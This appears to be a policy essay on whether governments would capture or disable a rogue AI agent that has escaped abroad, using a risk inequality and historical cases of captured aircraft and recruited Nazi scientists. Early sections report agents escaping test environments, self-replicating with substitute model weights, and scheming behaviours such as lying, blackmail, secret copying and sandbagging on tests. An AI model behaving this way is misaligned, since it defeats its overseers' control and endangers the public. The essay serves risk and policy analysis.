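# Why a state might capture a dangerous AI system instead of disabling it

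## The choice between capturing and disabling

A rogue AI system is one that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, whether because of its own aims, a badly specified task or an accident. Since it is software, it can end up on computers in a country that had no part in building it. That country's government can shut the system down or try to keep it for its military, intelligence, scientific or economic value. There is no public record of a government keeping one, although AI agents did escape company test environments in 2026. Any estimate of how likely this is must therefore rely on states' incentives and on past cases in which states kept something dangerous.

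Suppose a company trains a model and connects it to tools such as a web browser and a command line so that it can work through long tasks, which makes it what engineers call an agent. During a test, the agent escapes its environment, copies itself to a data centre abroad and keeps running there. The company traces it, admits that it has lost control, and asks the foreign government to switch off the machines and wipe the disks. The officials can have police in the building within the hour. But they suspect that the system is better than anything their own companies can build, and they know that the company has no good way to check whether they deleted it.

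A state could disable the system by stopping every copy within reach and deleting or sealing the model's files so that it cannot restart. It could capture the system by taking custody of it, or of a working copy, to study or use it. Or it could shelter the system by knowingly letting it keep running on its territory. Sheltering takes no technical skill, since a ministry can do it by leaving the company's request unanswered for a month.

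A state that disables an AI system but keeps its files can still capture it later. For example, a government might disable a system by locking its files on a disk in a vault. If the government runs those files a year later, it has captured the system, and nobody outside would have seen anything change.

Disabling a system can also be difficult for a state that wants to do it. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), responders first have to find the physical hardware, for instance by tracing the system's network address. Shutting it off is then fairly simple if the system is in data centres, but much harder if it has spread to personal computers. It is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread this way, and the options the paper lists for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid. A system in one building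 at a known address is a fair test of motive, because it is easy enough to disable that a state that fails to do so has mostly chosen not to.

The easy case, a rogue system in one building with a power switch, also falls short of what specialists mean by loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A state that keeps the system in the building running gives up the chance to stop it while that is still easy.

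### What there is to take

"The AI" in that data centre is really a bundle of things, and they are worth very different amounts.

The model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, matter most. A captor that has them can run as many copies of the model as its hardware allows, without the developer's permission and without paying for the original training. It can also train the model further to remove refusals that the developer put in. But the weights don't fully reveal how the model was made. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, list algorithmic techniques alongside model weights as things governments should help to protect, and a captor with only the weights would have to guess at many of those techniques.

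A running copy of an AI system holds information that its saved file does not, including the instructions it received, its current plan and perhaps the passwords it is using. This information is in working memory and disappears when the power is cut. If the system's weights are encrypted on disk and readable only in memory, the captor could lose those as well. Investigators who want to know what the system was trying to do therefore have a reason to leave it on, but the immediate danger it poses is a reason to shut it down.

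Ordinary software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, passes the model's output to its tools, stores its notes and restarts it when it stops. Competent engineers could write a replacement, but capturing the original along with the weights saves them time and shows them how the developer gets the model to carry out long tasks.

The logs record commands, messages and errors. They help a defender work out whom the system attacked and how, but they also show an attacker which break-in methods worked. Finally, capture yields any data the system collected from other people's machines, such as credentials, documents and source code. An intelligence service might well value this data more than the model, because using it requires no AI expertise and the owners may not know it was taken.

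Some motives for capturing a dangerous AI system are defensive. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants thought it valuable to capture and analyse versions of a rogue model to understand it. However, a government that wants to exploit such a model begins with the same steps as a defender who wants to study it.

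### Remote agents and copied weights

All of this assumes that the weights are in the building, and they may not be. Many companies never release their models' weights. Customers use an interface called an API to send requests over the internet to the company's servers and get answers back. An agent built on such a model can break into a computer abroad and run programs there while all of its reasoning takes place on the developer's hardware.

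A state that raids the foreign end of this arrangement finds the scaffold, the logs and the stolen data, but no model. It could leave the machine connected and watch the agent, or use the model's recorded answers to train an imitation. The developer can end both by refusing the agent's requests. A state can fully capture an agent only when the agent's weights are on hardware the state controls.

It will not always be obvious which model is running on a machine that a state seizes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which models reached through an API could not transfer their own weights, so they set up copies of a different model whose weights anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.6 got a working replica running in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Officials who seized a machine compromised in this way might capture only a model they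 could have downloaded for free, and not the one that broke in.

The rest of the argument concerns the agent whose weights really are there.

### How custody of software differs from custody of an object

A state that seizes a copy of an AI system, unlike a navy that seizes a ship, cannot be sure that the other side no longer has it, because the state does not know how many other copies exist. Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the safety group Palisade Research, who warns that a rogue AI could soon copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Even one copy in another country is enough to deprive the captor of exclusive possession, and the original developer usually has the weights.

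The other difference is that a captured AI system can act on the people who hold it. Gruetzemacher splits the response to an incident into two steps. Responders first contain the system by cutting it off from the computers, networks and power it depends on, and then neutralise it. The system may survive containment, but he wants it neutralised before the barriers are relaxed and normal life resumes. This is because a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices, may deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it, and may restart itself once the barriers loosen. A state that captures the system deliberately stops after the first step and keeps it contained. Gruetzemacher sets geopolitics aside, so his framework doesn't cover a government that wants to do this.

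The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes scheming by AI systems as a new kind of insider threat for armed forces. It lists behaviours including lying to users, trying to blackmail them, manipulating files, trying to make secret copies and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. Sandbagging may be the worst of these for a captor, which would rely on tests to find out what it has captured.

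An argument for capture is that software looks easier to contain than most other dangerous things, if the aim is only to study it. Containment means the barriers that keep a dangerous thing from acting outside the place that holds it. A model stored on a disconnected disk does nothing. A captor can run it on an isolated machine, pause it, reset it, put it through the same situation repeatedly and look at its internal workings while it responds. No one can do all of this with a prisoner or a virus.

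A captured system is safest as a sealed file, but the state gains almost nothing from it in that form. To get more out of it, staff have to run it, ask it questions and act on the answers. The most valuable uses, such as breaking into other countries' networks, also require connecting it to the outside world. Each of these steps gives the system a little more influence over events beyond the isolated machine.

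### When capture looks worthwhile

A simple inequality captures most of the trade-off. Call p the chance that containment fails, V the value of the system to the state that holds it, H the total harm if containment fails, and s the share of that harm which the state counts as its own. Suppose for now that disabling the system costs nothing and gains nothing, and that the state gets the value only if containment holds. Capture then looks worthwhile when

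(1 − p)V > p·s·H

The left side is the gain, weighted by the chance of getting it. The right side is the harm that the state expects and cares about. Solving for p shows that the state would go ahead only if the risk p is below V / (V + sH).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the system is worth 10 to the state, an escape would do 1,000 worth of harm in the world, and the state counts a tenth of that harm as its own. The highest risk of escape the state would accept to capture the system is then 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9%. If the state counted all the harm, the limit would be 10 / 1,010, or about 1%.

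The danger lies in the gap between those two figures. Suppose the chance of failure is 5%. The state expects a gain of 9.5 and a loss of 5, so it goes ahead. When everyone's losses are counted, the expected harm is 50 against the same gain of 9.5. The state has not misjudged the risk or behaved irrationally, but most of the expected harm falls on others.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a collection of highly capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, and that a system far better than people at nearly everything would speed up all later military innovation. A government that believed this would put V very high. But the second claim concerns AI well beyond what a state would be likely to capture this year, and a captured model becomes outdated quickly because developers keep releasing better ones. Its holders also have to trust it enough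 to use it. According to CNAS, the American military in effect took the army's Patriot air defence system offline after it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A captured AI would be harder to trust, because it would be much more complex and would have been found running out of control.

On H, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI (2025)* describes a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor, which could combine human or superhuman cognitive abilities with the speed, reach and scale of software. This is a judgement about what could happen and isn't based on any incident of that size. The reach also matters for s. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that a state which loses control of its AI endangers all the others, so much of the harm lands abroad. A state can have a low s without being callous if it plans around its own population, as most states do. The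 share rises if the system is likely to wreck the captor's own networks first, or if other governments would trace the escape and retaliate, because more of the harm then falls on the captor.

The inequality also depends on unstated assumptions that can change a real decision in either direction. Disabling might fail, in which case only the *extra* risk from capture should count against capturing. Other copies may already be loose, so one more escape would add less harm than the first did. Because p covers the whole time that the state holds the system, a 1% chance of failure each year comes to about 9.6% over ten years, which exceeds the limit in the first example. The table shows the other changes one at a time.

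| Change from the first example | Capture looks worthwhile if p is below |
|---|---|
| None (V = 10, H = 1,000, s = 0.1) | 9.1% |
| The state counts all the harm (s = 1) | 1.0% |
| The state counts a hundredth of the harm (s = 0.01) | 50% |
| The system is worth five times as much (V = 50) | 33% |
| Disabling has a 5% chance of failing, with the same harm | 13.6% |
| Other copies are loose, so this one adds only 100 of harm | 50% |

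The argument in the last row, "It is out there anyway," deserves some suspicion. It is sound for a single holder when the claim is true. But every other holder can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the system can escape from many more places.

### Fear of a rival

So far, disabling has been valued at zero, but few defence ministries would value it that way if they thought a competitor might end up with the same system. Rival denial (keeping or taking something mainly so that a competitor does not have it) changes the comparison even when the system is no more useful and no less dangerous than before.

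Suppose that disabling the system leaves a 50% chance of losing 20 to a rival, and that holding it prevents this loss. The expected loss from disabling is 10, so capture now has to beat −10 instead of zero. The limit on p doubles to 20 / 110, or about 18%. At a 15% risk of failure, a state with no such fear would disable the system, because capturing it has an expected value of −6.5. A state that fears its rival would capture it despite the expected loss, because −6.5 is better than −10.

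The assumption that custody removes the whole loss probably favors capture too much, because it fits physical things much better than software. Holding a ship denies it to everyone else, but holding one copy of a model doesn't stop a rival from using another. At best, the captor can keep pace with the rival or study the model's weaknesses. The limit should therefore rise by less for software.

A state could plausibly fear that a rival will gain control of a highly capable AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that such a rival would directly threaten the survival of its peers. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They use these precedents to argue that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.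 A government that already has the rogue system in its own data centre can respond to the same fear by keeping the system, without attacking anyone.

If two rival states each find a copy of the system, each has a reason to keep its copy because the other might. Both could be better off if both disabled their copies, but neither can easily check that the other has done so, because a deleted file and a hidden one look the same from abroad. A promise to delete does little to lower that 50%.

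### Four questions for the historical cases

No state is known to have captured a dangerous AI system, so there are no recorded values for p, V, H or s. But states have held other things that were both dangerous and valuable, and records of what they did can show whether governments behave even roughly as the inequality predicts. The same four questions apply to each case.

1. What did the holder gain? Officials at the time often expected far more than they got, so the expected and the actual gain need separate answers.
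2. What did the holder believe about the danger? A decision depends on the risk that officials thought they were running, which may be a long way from the risk they ran.
3. Did containment hold? A good outcome is weak evidence that the risk was small, because at a 9% chance of failure about ten holders in eleven get away with it.
4. Who bore the cost? If it fell mostly on people with no say in the decision, then s was low, whatever the holder said about its responsibilities.

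## Iran's capture of the American RQ-170 drone, and the Soviet copy of the B-29

In late 2011 an American spy drone stopped responding to its operators and came down, largely intact, in Iran. The United States asked for it back, but Iran kept it. The case is one of the closest historical parallels to an AI system that has escaped to a foreign data centre. The operators lost control of an advanced machine, a hostile government got to it first, and the owner had to choose between asking for it back, launching a raid and bombing it.

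The aircraft was an RQ-170 Sentinel, a jet-powered flying wing whose shape makes it hard to detect on radar. Lockheed Martin built it, and the US Air Force had flown the model since 2007 but had published very little about it. According to *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011), this one was on a CIA mission, though officials said it was unclear exactly where it had been flying. Its operators lost contact with it on 29 November. Iran announced the capture in early December and soon showed the drone on state television.

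### What brought it down

Iran claimed that its electronic warfare specialists had taken over the drone and landed it. The most detailed account, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, came from an anonymous engineer working on the captured aircraft. He said the Iranians first jammed the drone's communications links, which made it fall back on its autopilot. They then sent it false GPS signals, a technique called spoofing, so that it calculated that it was landing at its home base in Afghanistan when it was actually landing near the Iranian city of Kashmar. According to the engineer, the two places differ in altitude by only a few metres, and that difference caused the damage to the drone's underside, which Iran hid behind banners on television.

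Some of this is plausible. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the newspaper that someone could divert a drone this way, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had described such an attack in 2003. A hijacking would also explain why an aircraft that flew so high looked intact on the ground, although some American officials claimed it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for the cameras. The main technical objection is that the RQ-170 navigates chiefly by inertial sensors, which calculate its position from its own movements and use no outside signal that anyone could fake. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted the engineer's story.

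American officials blamed a malfunction. Herridge, a Fox News correspondent, reported that a ten-week CIA review had found that one of the drone's three main data streams had probably begun sending its operator bad information. The operator may then have landed the drone in the wrong place without realising. A congressional official familiar with the review was certain that Iranian jamming had played no part. But the investigators could not reproduce the fault and did not have the drone to examine. More than fourteen years later, IISS (2026), a research institute in London, described the circumstances as "not fully explained."

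The lesson of this case depends on why the drone came down. If it malfunctioned, Iran kept a machine it had acquired by luck. If Iranian specialists hijacked it, the case looks more like theft and suggests that a state might go after a valuable machine instead of waiting for one to turn up. Either way, Iran faced the same choice once the drone was on the ground.

### Why the United States left it there

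American officials did not at first think Iran had noticed the crash, so they seemed to have some time to act. Fox News, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described the options they considered. Commandos based in Afghanistan or allied agents already inside Iran could retrieve the drone, a team could sneak in and blow up what was left of it, or an aircraft could bomb the wreckage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*, the purpose was to deny Iran information that other American adversaries might also want.

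Nobody in the discussions pushed for any of these options. Iran might discover the operation and could call an American assault team on its soil an act of war. Former vice president Dick Cheney said afterwards that President Obama should have ordered an immediate airstrike. That would probably have kept the drone's secrets from Iran, but it would also have been an open attack on Iranian territory.

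On 12 December 2011, President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked Iran to return the drone. "We have asked for it back," he said in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki of Iraq* (Obama, 2011), and he said he would wait to see how Iran responded. ABC News' *Obama* (2011) noted that this was the first official confirmation of a request, after a week in which Pentagon and State Department officials had said they knew of none. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, said the same afternoon that she did not expect Iran to comply.

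Iran's defence minister replied that the Americans should apologise for violating Iranian airspace. Three years later, according to Majumdar's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?*, the commander of the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, was still calling the drone a war trophy. He suggested that the United States might get an Iranian copy instead of the original if it lifted its sanctions.

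This is some evidence against the idea that an owner will use force when a rival gets hold of its technology. The United States had commandos in a neighboring country, a single target on the ground and complete air superiority, and it still preferred to lose the drone. The evidence is limited because losing one stealth drone could not threaten America's survival, and Hendrycks and his co-authors are concerned with AI that might. Still, a company that asks a foreign government to delete an escaped model would be in a weaker position than Obama was, because it has no air force to use if the government refuses.

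### What Iran got out of the drone

For the first three years Iran claimed much more than it could demonstrate. Wynne's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* recounts that in April 2012 Hajizadeh said Iranian experts had mastered the aircraft's systems and were reproducing it. As proof, he offered decoded data showing that this particular drone had watched Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. American newspapers had reported RQ-170 flights over the compound a year earlier, so the claim proved little. In February 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's memory and showed the aircraft landing at Kandahar in Afghanistan. If the video is real, Iran recovered at least some recordings. A former American intelligence official had told Herridge that the data was probably encrypted, and that Iran was more likely to learn about the drone's materials and hardware.

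Iran displayed what it called a finished copy in May 2014. Industry sources dismissed the copies as cheap mockups in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake*, and Fox News placed the announcement in a long line of false Iranian claims about weapons. Then in November Iran said that a copy had flown. AIN's *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone* (2014) gave the date as 10 November, and reported a plan to put four copies into service by the following March. Iran broadcast footage of the flight and declared its version faster, more fuel-efficient and harder to detect than the original. A Pentagon spokesman answered that there was "no way" it matched American technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iranians fly knock-off of US stealth drone. Did they get it right?*

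Both governments had obvious reasons for their claims. Better evidence came in February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and recovered the wreckage. According to C4ISRNET's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff*, Brigadier General Tomer Bar of the Israeli Air Force called the drone a copy of the RQ-170 and said that the Iranians had "more or less duplicated it." In The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy*, outside experts who studied footage and photographs agreed about the shape. They thought the drone strongly resembled the Saeqeh, an armed flying wing that Iran had unveiled in 2016.

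But specialists disagreed about which aircraft it was. Bar identified it as a Shahed 171, the larger of Iran's two main designs based on the RQ-170. Alma Center's *Iran's "UAV Army"* (2023), from an Israeli research group, calls it a Shahed 141 and says it carried explosives. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, told Opall-Rome (2018) that a Shahed 171 should have a jet engine, but he saw no trail of hot air in the Israeli video. A drone with the outline of an RQ-170 but a much simpler engine would be a far smaller achievement than the one Iran announced.

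Iran did not copy the drone's stealth well either. Inbar pointed out that Israel had tracked the Iranian drone and shot it down, which showed Iran that it still had work to do. Lappin and Binnie later described another flying-wing model, the Shahed-197, after the Israeli military said it had intercepted two of them in March 2021. Photographs from a 2019 Iranian exercise show similar drones in jet and propeller versions. Ynet News' *Iran's 'mini B-2'* describes the fleet as a growing threat, particularly if Iran launched many drones at once, but quotes an assessment that Israeli systems can still detect and destroy them.

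IISS, which probably gives the fairest summary of the gain, says that Iran's Shahed company introduced several smaller designs inspired by the RQ-170, for surveillance and for combat. Iran clearly reproduced the general layout, but there is no good public evidence that it reproduced the sensors, the radar-absorbing materials or the software. Even the layout is weak evidence that having the aircraft helped, since engineers can copy an outline from photographs. The capture surely let Iranian engineers measure the aircraft, cut into it and see how someone else had solved problems they were about to face.

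They were also well prepared to use it. According to IISS, in the late 2000s the same company had copied an Israeli Hermes 200 drone that crash-landed in Iran, then enlarged the design into the Shahed 129, which first flew in 2012. Iran also says it captured a ScanEagle, a small and fairly simple American surveillance drone, in December 2012. It unveiled a copy called the Yasir less than a year later and put it into service. The RQ-170 was harder to copy, so the work took longer and the result was less complete. How much a state gains from a captured system depends heavily on what it can already build, and this probably holds for AI too. A state with skilled engineers and large data centres could do far more with stolen model weights than one without them.

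Iran has built few drones based on the RQ-170. By one count from 2019, it had built ten of a planned fifty Saeqehs. In April 2026, five weeks into a war with Iran, the United States published video of a strike on a flying-wing drone on the ground, which The Aviationist (2026) identified as a clone of the RQ-170. The United States had never stopped using the original, and flew it during its intervention in Venezuela the same year. Capturing one drone gave Iran some of the technology without taking any of it away from the United States.

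### An American copy of an Iranian drone

The United States has since copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, a cheap attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. The Shahed's design shows no obvious influence from the RQ-170. In December 2025 the Pentagon deployed a squadron of similar drones from SpektreWorks, an Arizona company that had reverse-engineered the Shahed. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) interpreted the deployment as a tacit admission that American industry had fallen behind in cheap weapons. The American version, called LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), costs about $35,000.

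According to Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy*, the American copy of the Shahed began as a practice target. The Pentagon wanted air-defence crews to train against something that behaved like a Shahed, so it gave SpektreWorks a captured one to work from. The target then became a weapon, which American forces fired at Iran in early 2026, and their own command announced that it was based on the Iranian design.

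A project that began as defence ended in use, because anyone who builds a realistic copy of an enemy weapon to practise against it has done most of the work of building the weapon. A government that captures a rogue AI system only to learn how to stop it could go the same way. To test its defences properly, it would have to make the system break into networks under controlled conditions, which would give it a working tool for doing so.

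### The bombers that landed near Vladivostok

The Soviet Union got much more out of captured aircraft than Iran did. In 1944 the United States was bombing Japan and Japanese-held Manchuria with the B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced bomber in the world. Three B-29s that could not return to base landed near Vladivostok, one in July and two in November. A fourth crashed on Soviet territory after its crew bailed out.

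The Soviet Union was America's ally against Germany but had signed a neutrality pact with Japan, and neutral states intern the aircraft and crews of countries at war. This gave Soviet officials a respectable reason to hold the bombers. They let the crews escape through Iran in early 1945 but refused American demands to return the planes. The pact does not explain why they dismantled and copied an interned bomber, or why they kept the planes after joining the war against Japan in August 1945.

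A better explanation is that the Soviet Union badly wanted a long-range bomber. It had built its own four-engined bomber, the Pe-8, only in small numbers, and the United States had turned down its requests for B-29s. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the American aircraft within two years. Engineers took one of the three B-29s apart to measure and draw its pieces, flew another for tests and training, and kept the third whole to check their work against.

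Copying the B-29 was difficult because American factories rolled aluminium sheet to thicknesses in fractions of an inch, while Soviet factories worked in millimetres. Rounding every thickness up would have made the bomber too heavy, and rounding down would have made it too weak, so the engineers had to rework the structure piece by piece. They used a Soviet engine and Soviet guns instead of copying the American ones. The finished aircraft, the Tu-4, weighed only about 1% more than a B-29.

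The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, about 34 months after the first B-29 had landed. Iran claimed the first flight of its RQ-170 copy about 35 months after capturing the drone, but the results were very different. Soviet factories built 847 Tu-4s by 1952, or about 280 for every bomber that had landed intact. When three Tu-4s flew over Moscow at an air show in August 1947, Western observers could suppose they were the three missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version that used parts from the originals.

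The Soviet Union had not yet tested an atomic bomb when Stalin ordered the B-29 copied. By October 1951 it had one that the copy, the Tu-4, could drop in a test, and the United States had to plan its air defences against a copy of its own bomber. This is the clearest example of a captor getting about as much as it hoped for, but it took nearly three years of work across a large part of Soviet industry. Someone who captures model weights and only wants to run the model can skip almost all of that work, because copying the file takes hours at most.

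### Giving an aircraft back after inspecting it

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, defected by flying his MiG-25 interceptor to Hakodate in northern Japan. Western air forces had feared the MiG-25 for years because it was extremely fast and they assumed it was also agile and sophisticated. The Soviet Union demanded the aircraft back. Japan eventually agreed, but Japanese and American specialists took it apart first. Japan returned it in crates about ten weeks after it had landed, with some parts missing.

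George H. W. Bush, who then headed the CIA, called the chance to examine the MiG-25 an "intelligence bonanza". The aircraft turned out to be less capable than the West had feared. It was heavy, built largely of steel, and very fast in a straight line, but otherwise unimpressive as a fighter. The Soviet Union got the aircraft back, but later fitted its MiG-25s with a different radar because the West now knew how the old one worked.

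China did something similar in 2001. On 1 April an American EP-3, a navy aircraft carrying equipment for intercepting communications, collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where its crew of 24 hurried to destroy what they could. China held the crew for 11 days and the aircraft for three months. It refused to let the Americans repair the EP-3 and fly it out, so a Lockheed Martin team dismantled it, and a chartered cargo plane carried it away in July.

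Japan and China returned the aircraft they held, while the Soviet Union and Iran did not. One way to explain the difference is to split the value of a captured object into what the state can learn by inspecting it and what it gets only by keeping it, K. Let D be the diplomatic damage from refusing to return the object. Once the inspection is over, returning it makes sense if D is greater than K.

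For the MiG-25, K was small. Neither Japan nor the United States planned to fly Soviet interceptors, and a few weeks of study had answered most of their questions. The EP-3 was an old airframe, and China had already had time to look through its interesting contents. China was also about to join the World Trade Organization in 2001, so a long quarrel with Washington would have been damaging. For the B-29s, K was large because Tupolev's engineers needed them as patterns for years, and D was small because the Americans wanted Stalin's help against Japan too much to press him hard over three bombers. Iran had no diplomatic relations with the United States and was already under sanctions, so refusing to return the drone did it little further harm. This is a reconstruction from the circumstances, since none of the four governments published its reasoning, but it fits all four decisions.

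It also suggests that returning a captured AI system would mean very little. An inspector who can copy the whole file learns everything by inspection, so K falls to nearly zero. The state could then hand over the disks and give up nothing, whereas Japan no longer had a MiG-25 once the crates had left.

### Why these cases say little about containment

A parked aircraft has practically no chance of escaping, so the right side of the inequality for capture, (1 − p)V > p·s·H, is close to zero. Capture then looks worthwhile whenever the aircraft has any value and the owner's anger is bearable. Iran, the Soviet Union, Japan and China all took the opportunity, as the inequality predicts. But almost any theory of how states behave would predict the same, so these cases are strong evidence that a valuable prize tempts states, but they show little about how governments weigh the danger of holding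 one.

The RQ-170 case offers slight evidence that the appeal of a prize can override a known danger. The Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that the Revolutionary Guards who first reached the drone knew it might be rigged to destroy itself, but "were so excited they could not stay away." If he was telling the truth, they approached it even though they would have borne all the harm themselves. But he was an anonymous source speaking during an Iranian triumph, and a story about brave, eager soldiers suited him. Even on his account, the danger was confined to one place and would have ended with the explosion.

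A captured aircraft does not act by itself, as a running AI system can. The specialists who dismantled the MiG-25 could trust their measurements, because a steel wing weighs the same no matter who weighs it. Specialists testing a captured AI system would have to allow for sandbagging, in which the system deliberately performs below its ability.

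## Operation Paperclip and the immunity given to Unit 731

After the Second World War, the United States brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to America to work for it, and it protected Japanese scientists who had killed prisoners in germ warfare experiments. These people resemble a rogue AI system more closely than a captured aircraft does, because they could mislead their interrogators, bargain over what they knew and win influence with their new employers. American officials had to put in writing how dangerous each German was, so historians can see how the officials reached their judgments.

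### The rule against active Nazis

In the summer of 1945 the US Army wanted the engineers who had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a secret project called Overcast to bring some of them to America temporarily. *Secret Agenda*, Linda Hunt's book on the programme (republished online by Exploring Real History, 2017), recounts that everyone in the discussions agreed to use the Germans' skills to defeat Japan, provided that someone dealt with the security risks. Japan surrendered before Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, reached the United States.

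The project went ahead anyway. According to O'Reagan's *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (2014), officials renamed it Paperclip when the first name leaked, and its purpose widened to include keeping German specialists away from other countries. It later covered industrial technology as well as weapons.

On 3 September 1946 President Truman approved a rule that barred the programme from bringing in anyone who had been a Nazi Party member and "more than a nominal participant" in the party's activities, or an active supporter of Nazism or militarism. Applying the rule meant judging how committed a Nazi each recruit had been.

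The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), which ran Paperclip, did much of that work. The National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* describes the JIOA as a subcommittee with one member each from army intelligence, naval intelligence, the air staff and the State Department. Three of the four came from services that wanted to employ the Germans. The JIOA administered the recruitment and also compiled the security dossiers, eventually more than 1,500. The State and Justice departments relied on these dossiers to decide whether a recruit could settle in America.

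### How the files changed

The US Army had early warnings about Wernher von Braun's rocket team. Walter Jessel, a German Jew serving as an American second lieutenant, questioned its members in 1945 and reported on their arrogance, duplicity and ideology. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex* judges his report remarkably accurate. Before surrendering, von Braun had ordered subordinates to hide tons of V-2 documents in a mine to use in bargaining.

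Von Braun had joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and the SS in 1940, where he rose to major. In September 1947 the American military government in Germany classed him as a potential security threat. This was a serious obstacle for the army, which wanted him to stay permanently.

Late that year Bosquet Wev, the navy captain who directed the JIOA, wrote to army intelligence in Europe about a list of specialists with similar reports. According to Hunt, who obtained the correspondence, Wev reasoned that the State and Justice departments were unlikely to admit anyone with that classification, so men whose knowledge the United States ought to deny to other nations might have to go home. He asked for a review of the cases and for new reports where appropriate. In February 1948 the military government produced a new report on von Braun. It still recorded his party membership and SS rank, but suggested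 that he might have been a mere opportunist and might not be a security threat.

O'Reagan cites Hunt's book but calls it "not an ideal work in some ways". The two reports on von Braun support Hunt's main point, because little about his past had changed in the five months between them. Wev asked for new reports because the old ones would keep the men out. That is a bad reason to reopen a security assessment, even if, as a defender of the JIOA could say, the first report was crude and the second more careful.

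Arthur Rudolph managed production at the underground V-2 factory near Nordhausen, where the SS supplied prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp as labour. About 20,000 of the camp's prisoners died. A 1945 American assessment described Rudolph as "100% Nazi, dangerous type" and recommended interning him. The JIOA later found nothing in his records to show that he was a war criminal or an ardent Nazi. But according to the Press Herald, Rudolph had told American investigators in 1947 that he attended a hanging of inmates during the war.

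He later directed the project that built the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the moon. He left the United States in 1984, after the Justice Department discovered his part in persecuting prisoners at the factory. The government had had his account of the hanging since 1947.

*The Office of Special Investigations* (Feigin, 2008), the Justice Department's own history of its Nazi-hunting unit, covers his case. The department withheld dozens of pages of the history until The New York Times obtained a copy. The Press Herald reported that the study shows recruiters got around Truman's rule, and J. Weekly quoted its conclusion that America became "in some small measure a safe haven for persecutors".

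Other recruits also left after outsiders exposed them, not because the JIOA decided it had misjudged their files. The National Archives notes that Georg Rickhey, another former official at the V-2 factory, left America in 1947 to face a military tribunal, which acquitted him. Walter Schreiber, who had been instrumental in medical experiments on concentration camp inmates, fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column about him.

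Competition between the services weakened the screening further. Hunt writes that the navy dropped Rudolf Hermann, a wind tunnel specialist, after a warning that his uncertain politics, his wife's Nazi sympathies and his subordinates' distrust could damage its project. Colonel Donald Putt then brought him to Wright Field, the Army Air Forces' research base in Ohio, despite the reports. When any of several offices can accept a candidate, he needs to satisfy only the least cautious one. If four offices each had an independent 80% chance of rejecting an unsuitable recruit, all four would reject him only 41% of the time.

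### Keeping the Germans from the Soviet Union

Wev was arguing from rival denial. He also said that sending the specialists back to Germany would threaten security more than any Nazi sympathies they still had. In the earlier inequality, he was assigning a large negative value to not keeping them.

On the night of 22 October 1946, Soviet forces removed German specialists from the Soviet zone of occupation in a single operation, along with their families and equipment. Malone, in *Book Review*, counts about 3,000 scientists, engineers and others, while counts of the specialists alone are a little above 2,000. Most were back in Germany by 1958.

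The Soviet operation came seven weeks after Truman approved the rule for Paperclip, so it cannot have caused the American policy. But it made the argument for denying engineers to the Soviet Union much easier to win. By late 1947, anyone who wanted to send an engineer home had to explain why the Soviets would not then take him.

Keeping an asset from a rival worked better with people than it would with software, since an engineer in Texas could not also design missiles near Moscow. But a state that recruits someone mainly to keep him from a rival may have no work for him. Cassidy (2019) says in *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* that many of the displaced scientists remained underused because they were not needed.

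### What the United States gained

Paperclip's great success was in rocketry. Von Braun's group worked for the army in Texas and then in Huntsville, Alabama, where it built the Redstone missile. A rocket developed from the Redstone put the first American satellite into orbit in 1958. In a review of O'Reagan's book on the postwar search for German technology, Malone quotes O'Reagan's judgement that von Braun's role in the Saturn V "seems to have been crucial".

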